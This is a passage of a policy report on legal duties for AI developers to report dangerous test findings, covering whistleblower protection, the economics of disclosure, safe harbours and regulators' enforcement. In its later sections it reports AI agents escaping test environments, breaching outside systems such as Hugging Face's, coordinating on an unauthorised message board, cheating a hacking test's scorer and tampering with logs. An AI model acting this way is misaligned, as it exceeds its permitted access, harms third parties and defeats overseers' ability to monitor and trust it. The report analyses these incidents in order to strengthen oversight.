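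Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses:

- It protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". The employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and the company could use almost any response as a defence.
- It covers violations of federal law but not state law, so an employee who revealed that a company had ignored SB 53 could not rely on that part of the bill.
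- It leaves out staff of independent testing organisations, who work with a developer but not for it.
- It cancels a confidentiality agreement only after a protected disclosure, and doesn't stop a company from using one to discourage the disclosure.
- It includes no civil penalty. They propose up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

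The phrase "appropriately respond" is vague because no law establishes what a company should do when it learns of a danger. Requiring companies to report dangers would ease this problem. If the law required a report within 72 hours, a company that had not filed one would struggle to call its response appropriate. But the bill covers only federal violations, and this limit would matter more if states continued to write most of the reporting duties. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to state laws on AI, which seems necessary if it is to support those duties.

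### Internal first, free choice or a personal duty

A legislature must also decide where employees should take a concern first. New York's labour law normally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. It makes exceptions for cases such as imminent danger, likely destruction of evidence, and a supervisor who already knows and won't act. There are sensible reasons to tell the employer first. The company can stop a test the same afternoon, and sensitive material, such as virology transcripts, stays inside the company. A colleague may also be able to show that the result is a mistake.

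But the rule makes it easier for the company to guess who later called the regulator, and it delays the virologist, who has little time. New York's exceptions might cover her, since her manager knows of the result and has kept the date, but she would have to judge that correctly before she knew whether the law protected her. A legislature that wants internal reports first should at least set a short limit, perhaps ten days, after which an employee may report outside the company without giving a reason.

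California, Illinois and the EU let employees choose whether to report inside or outside the company first, although the EU Directive encourages them to start inside if that is likely to work. Most employees already have good reasons to do so, because they know the people there, the company can usually act faster, and even a legal outside report may damage their career. Some will still go outside over a misunderstanding that a colleague could have cleared up in ten minutes. But a company can encourage employees to come to it first by answering their concerns, without a law that removes protection from those who don't.

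The third possibility is to require certain employees to report, as chemical law does. This would help the virologist in one respect, because a manager would find it harder to resent her for disloyalty if the law required her to report. SB 53 gives covered employees a right to disclose dangers but does not require them to.

A personal duty to report would work badly in AI testing if it applied to every tester. The evidence is often ambiguous, and a scientist who could be penalized for misjudging a transcript might report everything, or avoid meetings where she would hear bad news. Some capable people would avoid safety jobs.

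It is probably best to let employees choose whether to report outside the company, and to place a personal duty to do so only on the executive who signs the company's reports and on that person's deputy. Those two can see the whole file and have the authority to act on it. A tester should have no further obligation once she has passed the result to the company's intake team, but she should keep the right to report it outside the company.

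### What a duty leaves for employees to do

When a company complies with a reporting duty, its employees should have less need to report outside it, because the regulator would already have results like the virologist's. But DuPont was under a duty to report when it kept its PFOA results to itself for two decades, and EPA could not ask for documents it didn't know existed. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty. The duty should still make whistleblowing more effective, because an employee who reports a missed deadline can tell the regulator which result to ask for and roughly when the company confirmed it. That is much easier to investigate than a general warning that a model seems dangerous.

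Some employees would still report the company for failing to file when it had already filed. If the company filed on day 13 without telling the engineer, he might call the attorney general on day 14. LawAI similarly says that SB 53's 24-hour rule gives developers a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again out of caution. The company should tell everyone who worked on the finding when it filed and with whom. It should also let the virologist read how the report describes her result, so that she doesn't assume the regulator knows more than it does.

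The duty could also make employees less willing to speak inside the company. A tester who thinks any remark could start a 72-hour deadline may wait until she is certain, and the company would lose time it could have used to repeat the test. Retaliation law doesn't help much, because she may fear dismissal less than annoying her colleagues with a false alarm that reached the government. The risk is greatest if the law treats every suspicion as a finding, and smaller if the company has a short period to check a result and can close weak concerns without filing. Nobody has measured how staff at AI companies would respond. Some already keep doubts to themselves because they expect the company to do nothing, and a duty might persuade them to speak.

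## Keeping the duty from discouraging tests and candour

A tester who worries about starting a 72-hour deadline can keep her doubts to herself, and her company can cancel the test altogether. If the virologist's employer had expected a bad result to delay the launch, it could have assigned her other work and still complied fully with a reporting duty. This is the most serious objection to a finding trigger, and stricter enforcement doesn't answer it, because a company that never ran the test has no finding to report.

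### Why a disclosure rule can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described this problem in consumer markets in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. They reached a conclusion they called paradoxical: a seller will test its product and disclose the result if the law doesn't require disclosure, but may not test if it does. If testing is cheap and no law applies, buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so the seller does better to test and publish. Once the law forces sellers to publish whatever they know, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, so some sellers will prefer not to test.

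*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that testing costs money and that some companies can do it more cheaply than others. Without a disclosure rule, a company in this model publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers distrust silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested, so the company loses less by hiding a bad result than by admitting it.

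Let π(h) be the profit from a product that buyers know will cause harm h. With a disclosure rule, a test is worth the average of π(h) over all possible results, minus the profit from selling an untested product. Without the rule, let s be the harm that buyers expect from a silent company's product. A result below s earns the company an extra π(h) − π(s), and a result above s leaves its profit unchanged, because it can stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell show that a test is always worth more to the company without the rule. The company can hide bad news, and it gains more from good news because buyers are more suspicious of silence than they would be under the rule.

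The paper doesn't conclude that disclosure rules are a mistake. Either system can be better for society, depending on the costs. Its case for voluntary disclosure is that more companies test, some get good results, and buyers who would wrongly have avoided the product buy it. That benefit is of little use to a regulator worried about an epidemic, who mainly needs the bad results. The paper therefore supports the worry that a duty to disclose discourages testing much better than it supports leaving disclosure to AI companies. However, its model leaves out the possibility that a company quietly fixes what it finds, which is one advantage of secret testing.

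The disclosure rule would not affect testing if companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, even when they had not been careless. Buyers would know they would be compensated, so bad news would not deter them. This argument fails for a harm as large as an epidemic, because no AI developer could pay for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw. Finding it would be worth $50 million to the company, because it could fix the model before the flaw caused an expensive accident. The test is then worth 10 per cent of $50 million, or $5 million, so the company runs it.

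Now suppose the law requires the company to report any flaw, and reporting costs it $35 million. Of this, $20 million comes from postponing the launch and $15 million from lawsuits and bad publicity. After these costs, finding the flaw is worth only $15 million. The test is then worth $1.5 million, less than it costs to run, so an honest company doesn't run it.

A safe harbour that removed the lawsuits and the publicity would cut the cost of reporting to $20 million. The test would then be worth $3 million, and the company would run it again. With these figures, any protection that brings the cost of reporting below $30 million is enough to make the test worth running.

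The duty would lead the company to drop its tests for unlikely dangers first, and these probably include most of the catastrophic ones. Without the duty, the company would run a $2 million test if the chance of finding the flaw were above 4 per cent. With the duty, the chance would have to be above 13 per cent, or above 7 per cent if the safe harbour were added.

A less honest company could run the test and hide the result. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that people report themselves only if the penalty for doing so is no higher than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If reporting would cost the company $35 million in delay, lawsuits and publicity, and it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine for hiding the result must exceed $70 million to make reporting cheaper. This assumes that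 being caught costs the company only the fine. If it also brought the same delay, lawsuits and publicity, any fine above $35 million would be enough.

| Law and company | What a flaw costs the company | Value of the test, minus its $2m cost | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | $3m | Tests and need not report |
| Duty; honest company | $35m to report | –$0.5m | Doesn't test |
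| Duty and a $40m fine; dishonest company | $20m, half the fine | $1m | Tests and hides the flaw |
| Duty and an $80m fine; dishonest company | $35m, since reporting is cheaper than half the fine | –$0.5m | Doesn't test |
| Duty, an $80m fine and a safe harbour; either company | $20m to report | $1m | Tests and reports |

When the duty is weakly enforced, only the dishonest company tests for flaws, because it can hide what it finds. Raising the fine stops it from hiding flaws, but it then stops testing too. The regulator gets the information only when a large fine is combined with a safe harbour.

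California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly affect this calculation, but the fine of $2 million a day in Representative Moran's bill would pass $70 million after 35 days.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that self-reporting can save regulators work. If the penalty for offenders who report equals the average penalty silent offenders can expect, companies have as much reason to avoid causing harm as before, but the authority no longer has to track down the ones that report. An AI office with a dozen staff would benefit from this more than most agencies.

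### Fines that punish monitoring

A company that monitors its models has a similar problem, because its own alerts may become the evidence against it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the example of a company that is liable for any wrongdoing by its employees. If the company doesn't monitor them, five employees break the law, and the authorities catch each with a probability of one in five. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. The company can expect to pay one fine without monitoring (5 × 1/5) and one and a half with it (3 × 1/2), plus the cost of the monitoring. A higher fine would make monitoring even less attractive.

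The same reasoning applies to AI agents that break into other people's computers. Monitoring lets engineers stop the agents and fix the cause, although it doesn't deter the agents as it might deter employees. A law that fined OpenAI a fixed sum for every intrusion in its old records would have given it a reason not to search them.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high standard penalty, with a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. In their simplest version, each penalty is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each offence in their example did $10 million of harm, the fine per detected offence would be $50 million for a company that didn't monitor and $20 million for one that did. The first company could expect to pay $50 million in total for five offences, and the second $30 million for three. Monitoring would therefore save the company $20 million in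 expected fines, which equals the harm from the two offences it prevents, so the company would monitor whenever monitoring cost less than the harm it prevented.

A court has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring and may get it wrong, particularly for a technology that changes every few months. Arlen and Kraakman accept this but argue that even a poorly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas liability alone may produce none.

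### Requiring the tests

A legislature could also make testing mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, a disclosure duty would not discourage testing. In the worked example, a company that has to run the test spends the $2 million regardless, so the prospect of having to report the result can't deter it from testing.

Requiring tests doesn't stop a company from hiding what it finds. Once the company has found the flaw, it can either pay $35 million to report it or hide it and risk the fine, and hiding it is cheaper if the fine is below $70 million. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least sometimes, discover what a company knows.

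Governments also have only a rough idea of what to require. At the time of the paper, American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A required set of questions about viruses would similarly cover only the dangers its writers had thought of. The virologist found the danger she did because she knew where beginners fail. A company could also ask the required questions in a way that drew very little out of the model.

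The law should require a minimum of testing for the worst dangers, so that no company can avoid a basic biological test by claiming that the result might be expensive. But much of what companies discover will come from voluntary tests, which a safe harbour has to protect.

### Meta's research on children

Meta may have limited its research for such reasons. In September 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children and virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on young people's safety after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. According to the *Post*, researchers were advised to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their communications, and to avoid words such as "illegal" when describing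 their findings.

Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

Meta's reply answers only part of the allegation, because the number of approved studies doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed. But these are still allegations, and lawyers can have good reasons to restrict research on children, such as privacy law.

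If the employees are right, Meta became cautious because of leaks and possible lawsuits, not because it had to report its findings to a regulator. Companies therefore already have reasons not to look for risks, and rejecting a reporting duty wouldn't remove them. A duty without any protection would probably make this caution worse, but one that came with limits on how others could use the reports might reduce it.

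### Evidence from environmental self-reporting

The best evidence on how companies respond to leniency comes from pollution regulation. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency has offered, under its audit policy, to waive the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company finds the violation itself, discloses it promptly, corrects it and prevents it from happening again. The scheme is voluntary, unlike the duty to report chemical risks.

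In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, and that regulators moved enforcement effort away from them. This is encouraging, although companies that volunteer may be better run to begin with. In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short found fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution at sites with clean records, but not at sites with a history of problems, which worry regulators most.

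The disclosures themselves were less impressive. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared every case filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with the violations that regulators had found themselves. More than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping rather than pollution itself. This may be partly because the policy offered companies too little. Regulators could still recover the money a company had saved by breaking the law, and companies couldn't be sure that they would escape prosecution.

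Leniency also seems to need enforcement behind it, though the evidence is mixed. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that regulators had to put substantial enforcement effort into getting companies to take part. Other researchers who studied the same policy found no sign that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to use it. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes later work by Short and Toffel suggesting that surveillance by regulators does more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

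All this evidence concerns voluntary reports of violations, whereas the virologist's company hasn't broken a pollution limit or any similar rule. For AI, the evidence supports the fairly modest conclusions that leniency can bring in honest reports from companies that are already well run, and that a voluntary scheme will mostly bring in reports of minor problems.

### What a safe harbour should protect

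GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. A pilot makes sense, since nobody knows how AI companies would respond. The drafters would still have to decide which negative consequences of reporting to shield companies from, and each protection would leave someone else worse off.

Moran's bill would largely keep a company's report out of court. A scientist could then write that a model's filters are untested with much less risk of the report becoming evidence in a lawsuit. But people the model later injures may struggle to prove what the company knew.

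The law can reduce that drawback by protecting the report but not the facts in it. The virologist's original memo, her transcripts and the test logs would all exist without the duty, so a court should be able to see them. Otherwise a company could keep its most damaging documents out of court by attaching them to a report.

Many American states went further for environmental audits. By the end of 1996, at least 18 had created some form of *audit privilege*, which keeps a company's audit reports out of legal proceedings. In some states the privilege also covered photographs, notes and surveys made for the audit. Arlen and Kraakman considered this better than plain liability but worse than a reduced penalty for companies that monitor and report. The privilege can shield the individuals who broke the law, and the government wastes money rediscovering what the company already knows. It also removes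 one reason for companies to avoid audits but gives them no positive reason to conduct them.

Companies can try to make their findings privileged by sending them all through a lawyer, but courts don't always accept this. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold some communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers about limiting their findings on harm to teenagers. Meta disagreed with the ruling, called the discussions routine and said no findings had been deleted. An AI reporting law should state that a finding doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer received it first. Companies would find this much easier to accept if their reports had some protection of their own.

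**Confidentiality.** SB 53 already exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests. This shields companies from bad publicity and keeps dangerous details, such as the virology transcripts, away from people who would misuse them. But customers and other developers learn nothing from the reports, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator acted on them. A sensible rule would keep the technical details secret for as long as they are dangerous and publish a summary, perhaps six months after the report. Removing the company's name from the summary would help only a little, because so few companies train frontier models that readers would often guess it.

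Companies that report their own offences should get a larger penalty reduction when the authorities are less likely to find out anyway. Arlen and Kraakman criticised the US sentencing guidelines of the 1990s because a large company might get only half off its fine for reporting an offence and cooperating. At that rate, reporting is worthwhile only if the company thinks it otherwise has at least a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If the chance is 10 per cent, the reduction would have to be 90 per cent.

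A modest reduction in the penalty should be enough to get a company to report an intrusion into another company's system, because the victim may notice it anyway, as Hugging Face did. The reduction would have to be almost total for an internal test result, which has no victim and perhaps a handful of witnesses.

But a reduced penalty does little to encourage candour about most risks, because the company has usually committed no offence. It isn't illegal, for example, for a model to be able to give dangerous information about viruses. The virologist's employer would worry about lawsuits, bad publicity and a late launch. Limits on how the report can be used would help with lawsuits, and confidentiality would help with publicity.

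Safe harbours should not shield companies from launch delays. In the worked example, the $20 million cost of delay remains once the costs of lawsuits and publicity are removed. It should remain, because much of the point of reporting a dangerous model is to hold it back. Regulators can reduce the cost by answering quickly. If the virologist's company reported on day 13 and heard nothing until day 60, its competitors would learn that testing can lead to long delays, which would give them a reason to test less.

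### Aviation's confidential channel

American aviation workers can report mistakes to an agency separate from their regulator. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Pilots trust NASA more than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mainly because the FAA can punish them and NASA cannot.

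Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to enforce its regulations. A pilot who has reported a mistake can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, but only if:

- the violation was unintentional;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
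- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The FAA may still record the violation. Reporting an accident or a crime brings no immunity, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

The system is one of many. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. They also cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. That share is high, but nobody loses a licence over a collision with wildlife, and people are much less forthcoming about their own errors.

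An AI version could take reports from testers, engineers and contractors about problems that the reporting duty doesn't clearly cover, such as a blind spot in monitoring or an alert that a colleague dismissed. It should be outside the agency that enforces the duty. It would let cautious employees raise doubts without triggering their company's reporting deadline.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misheard the same instruction, but an account of a virology test on an unreleased model could point to one company and perhaps to one person. The channel's staff might have to hold reports until they had several similar ones, which would slow the channel down. Aviation's channel mainly helps an industry learn from mistakes, but somebody has to act on the virologist's result within five weeks, so she should use her company's intake team or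 go to the regulator.

The exclusions would also need rewriting for AI. Aviation can exclude accidents from its channel because everyone can recognise a crash. An AI channel could exclude intrusions into outsiders' systems, theft of model weights and deliberate breaches of a safety rule, which should all go through the mandatory route. It should still accept reports from people who made an honest mistake, such as an engineer who switched off the wrong safeguard.

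A separate FAA programme covers airlines themselves. The agency normally waives the fine if an airline discloses an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. The duty to report AI risks would fall on companies, so this programme is a closer model for their safe harbour than NASA's channel, which better suits their staff.

### Findings that companies share with one another

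A reporting duty could also make companies less open with their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will "rationally limit" what they share if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

The Forum is right about this. Suppose the virologist's company discovers a way of wording questions that gets past its filters, and suspects that the same trick works on other companies' models. The company should be able to warn the others that afternoon. If the law treated the warning as proof that the company had confirmed a reportable danger, its lawyers would want to read the warning first, and the other companies would get it a week later.

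The law could therefore provide that sharing a finding does not by itself start a deadline or count as an admission. Sharing should also not stop a deadline already running. Without that second rule, a company could tell competitors about a dangerous model and claim that it had dealt with the matter properly.

The companies that receive the warning have learned that their own models may be unsafe, but they haven't confirmed it, and the easiest way to avoid having to report is not to check. The consumer product rule would address this by treating a company as knowing what a reasonable check would have shown.

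The Forum's agreement may need a small change. It lets members use shared information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations and incident response, and the list doesn't expressly include telling a regulator. A legal duty would normally override a private agreement, but the statute should say so, because a company that wants to stay silent could otherwise cite its promise to a competitor.

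### When protection becomes impunity

If reporting removed every consequence, a company would have less reason to build a safe model. Something like this seems to have happened with pollution. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws protecting companies that audited themselves. Audit privileges and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less to fear from polluting. Those states also did more inspections.

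This fits Arlen and Kraakman's view that a company which does everything right should still pay something for the harm it causes. A safe harbour should therefore cover reporting but leave the company responsible for the danger. If the virologist's employer reported her result on day 13, nobody should be able to use that report against it in court. If the company then launched the model on day 35 with filters it knew to be weak, and somebody used the model to make a virus, the victims should still be able to sue the company.

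A safe harbour should also depend on how promptly a company reports. A company that reports after a victim has already found the intruder has told the regulator very little, so it should get little or no protection. The safe harbour should encourage warnings as prompt as the one OpenAI gave JFrog, but it should not cover OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which came too late.

Some exclusions from protection would do more harm than good. The sentencing guidelines that Arlen and Kraakman studied gave a company no credit for its monitoring if a senior manager had committed the offence, so companies had no reason to monitor their senior managers. The guidelines also gave credit for cooperating only to companies that accepted responsibility, which usually meant pleading guilty. A company might then have to confess before it knew whether anything had happened. An AI law should instead withdraw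 protection from companies that conceal a finding, falsify a report or continue the dangerous practice after reporting it.

A company should lose the safe harbour for repeated failures with the same cause. Aviation's five-year rule stops a careless pilot from filing a form after every mistake, and the finding that self-policing helped only at sites with clean records suggests caution with companies that have bad ones. But a frontier developer runs millions of tests and will have something to report every year. If it lost the safe harbour after any second report, it would stop looking after the first. A company should therefore lose protection if its agents escaped three times through the same unrepaired server, but not if it found three different problems.

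## Checking that companies report and acting on what they say

Safe harbours make reporting less risky for a company, but some companies will still withhold test results they dislike. Suppose the virologist's employer had to report her result by day 13 and sent nothing. The regulator might still learn of the result from an auditor, documents it had demanded, an outside evaluator, someone the model had harmed, or the virologist herself.

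### How a regulator could find an unreported danger

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

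This audit covers procedure, so the auditor must describe any material departures from the law but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. An auditor could correctly pass the virologist's employer, because Illinois law doesn't require a company to report a result like hers. If it did, an auditor who compared the company's register of warnings with its filed reports would soon notice the missing report. A warning that never reached the register would be much harder to find, and the audit might come months after the launch.

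The state will also see less than the auditor. The developer must send a redacted audit report to the emergency agency and the attorney general, but it keeps the full version. The agency should have the right to read the full version on request. Good auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

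A regulator that can demand documents doesn't have to wait for an auditor. The EU's AI Office has had this power since 2 August 2026. Documents can show what a company knew and when, but the regulator must know roughly what to ask for. The EPA, for example, could not ask DuPont for results it had never heard of. Broad, regular requests would help. A regulator could ask every developer each quarter for a list of all its biological tests, including abandoned ones, and then request the files for any that looked odd.

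Regulators cannot obtain data that a company has deleted, so GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This may be the most useful of its proposals, since OpenAI and Anthropic could search their old test runs in 2026 only because they had kept them. For the virology result, the company should have to keep the full transcripts, the model version and settings, and the messages in which anyone decided what to do about it.

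Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company has not recognised. In May 2026 METR published a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which supplied their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or covering their tracks. The reporting laws then in force would probably not have produced such a list. But evaluators depend on what the company shows them, and a team studying disobedient agents would have little reason to ask about viruses.

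The victims of an intrusion don't need the company's cooperation, but they may not know who is responsible. The agents that breached Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was behind them. It went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion, as Services Australia apparently did for 12 weeks.

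GovAI wants more reliable *agent attribution*, so that people can trace an agent to its developer. Victims would then be much better witnesses, although an agent that has escaped its developer's controls might not carry the label identifying that developer. Security researchers can sometimes trace agents themselves. According to Euractiv, independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, in which they say OpenAI's agents targeted an online software registry. Neither victims nor researchers could have discovered the virology result, because it would harm nobody until somebody misused the model.

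Employees are the most likely source for a result like that. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool, and Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also takes complaints and has a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A regulator can learn from an employee's tip which document to demand. But many employees know only part of what happened, and a regulator can't rely on one person being willing to risk a career. Interviews help because an engineer who would never volunteer information might answer a direct question. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation.

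### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

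The investigators had planned to stay for two days. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had put together the datasets and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts, because their second report had noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI deserves some credit for this. But the episode shows how much visiting investigators depend on the company to select the evidence, and a less cooperative company could have withheld the missing data.

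*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore require companies to store copies of their logs where the agents can't reach them.

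The investigation covered only part of what happened. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, though the full report gives the incident's dates as 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period excludes the message board that an OpenAI team saw in late May, the RubyGems incident that month and the Medicare intrusion of 18 June. The investigators also studied how the agents behaved and did not examine why staff let the test continue or how the company decided whom to tell. Those decisions matter more for judging a reporting duty, and the main evidence on them is still OpenAI's own report.

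GovAI accepts that voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. To do that reliably, the investigators should choose the dates and decide which records they need. They should also have to tell the regulator about any serious danger they find, as the FRONTIER Act would require of its verifiers.

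### The European inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office has gone further than any American regulator in questioning a company about a report it received. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their breaches before they told the public. An official said in July that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a news report carried by Euronext. OpenAI also notified the Office of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Neither OpenAI nor the Office appears to have published the notification, so outsiders can't judge how complete it was.

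Three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, says the Office judged the documents insufficient.

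The Office has apparently not explained in public what was missing, but its questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), give some idea. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI may have described one breach without saying enough about the others or about what it had fixed, though this is a guess. The state reporting forms would allow the same omissions.

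In early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had called the matter an investigation, as others have since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, either that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

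Formal proceedings might still leave the reporting duty untested. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers research on unreleased models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The proceedings would then be about OpenAI letting its agents escape rather than what it told the Office afterwards, and they would not clarify what other companies must report.

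The inquiry has also been slow. Almost 20 weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the Commission was still reading replies. That pace is tolerable for deciding on a fine, because the companies are entitled to defend themselves, but it would be too slow to help with a model that goes on sale in five weeks.

### What should happen after a report arrives

A regulator needs a much faster procedure for deciding whether a report is urgent. Ziosi and colleagues count *triage*, or sorting reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. In the invented example, the virologist's employer reports on day 13 that its model gives useful advice about growing a virus and that nobody has tested the filters. The official who opens the report should ask the same day whether anyone could already misuse the model, and should find a biologist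 to read the transcripts. This report is urgent because about 300 employees had access to the model until recently.

EU law already has a deadline that could serve as a model. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about systemic risks. If the panel issues a formal alert about a model, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre, writing for the news agency Agence Europe. The same limit would give the virology regulator until day 27, eight days before the launch. A week would be better where a company has already set a launch date.

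The regulator should first ask questions that could change its decision, such as whether the filters stop reworded questions and whether models already on sale have the same ability. If the answers are worrying, someone independent of the company should repeat the test. Having a second virologist at the company repeat it is better than nothing, but working for the same employer toward the same launch date could bias her judgment.

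GovAI also recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that somebody check that they carry out those plans. In the example, the filters blocked nearly all of the original questions but little more than half of the reworded ones. If the company only had to prove that it had repaired the filters, it could tune them to the 24 questions it already had. An outside tester should therefore write new questions and keep them from the company until the test.

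Other developers need to hear about the weakness too, since their filters may share it. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, which is far too slow for a weakness that can still be exploited. The regulator should send other developers a confidential warning within days, without the dangerous details, and publish an account later.

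### Powers and staff

California's Office of Emergency Services would struggle to do most of this. SB 53 requires it to receive reports, review them and publish the annual summary, but gives it no express power to demand documents, question employees or examine a model. The attorney general can obtain documents in a lawsuit, but must first suspect a violation. The law is meant to combine trust in companies with checks by public bodies, but at least for incident reports, it relies much more on trust. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

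The Office has begun to build some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write that report while at the University of Oxford, now works there. But another of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.

The AI Office is better equipped. It can require companies to supply information and give it access to their models. Pisonero Hernández, also of Agence Europe, reported that earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. McNeil writes that it was adding 38 more to monitor AI companies. If all 38 worked on safety, the office would have two or three safety staff for each company that received the August requests, and they would have much other work besides reading incident reports.

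Some campaigners think this is still too little. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the Act's strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removing a model from the market. The first request seems more important for a reporting duty, because the Office can't punish omissions it can't detect.

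### Penalties and enforcement so far

| Law | Maximum penalty for failing to report | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No known penalty for a missing report |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones | None; in force from 1 January 2027 |
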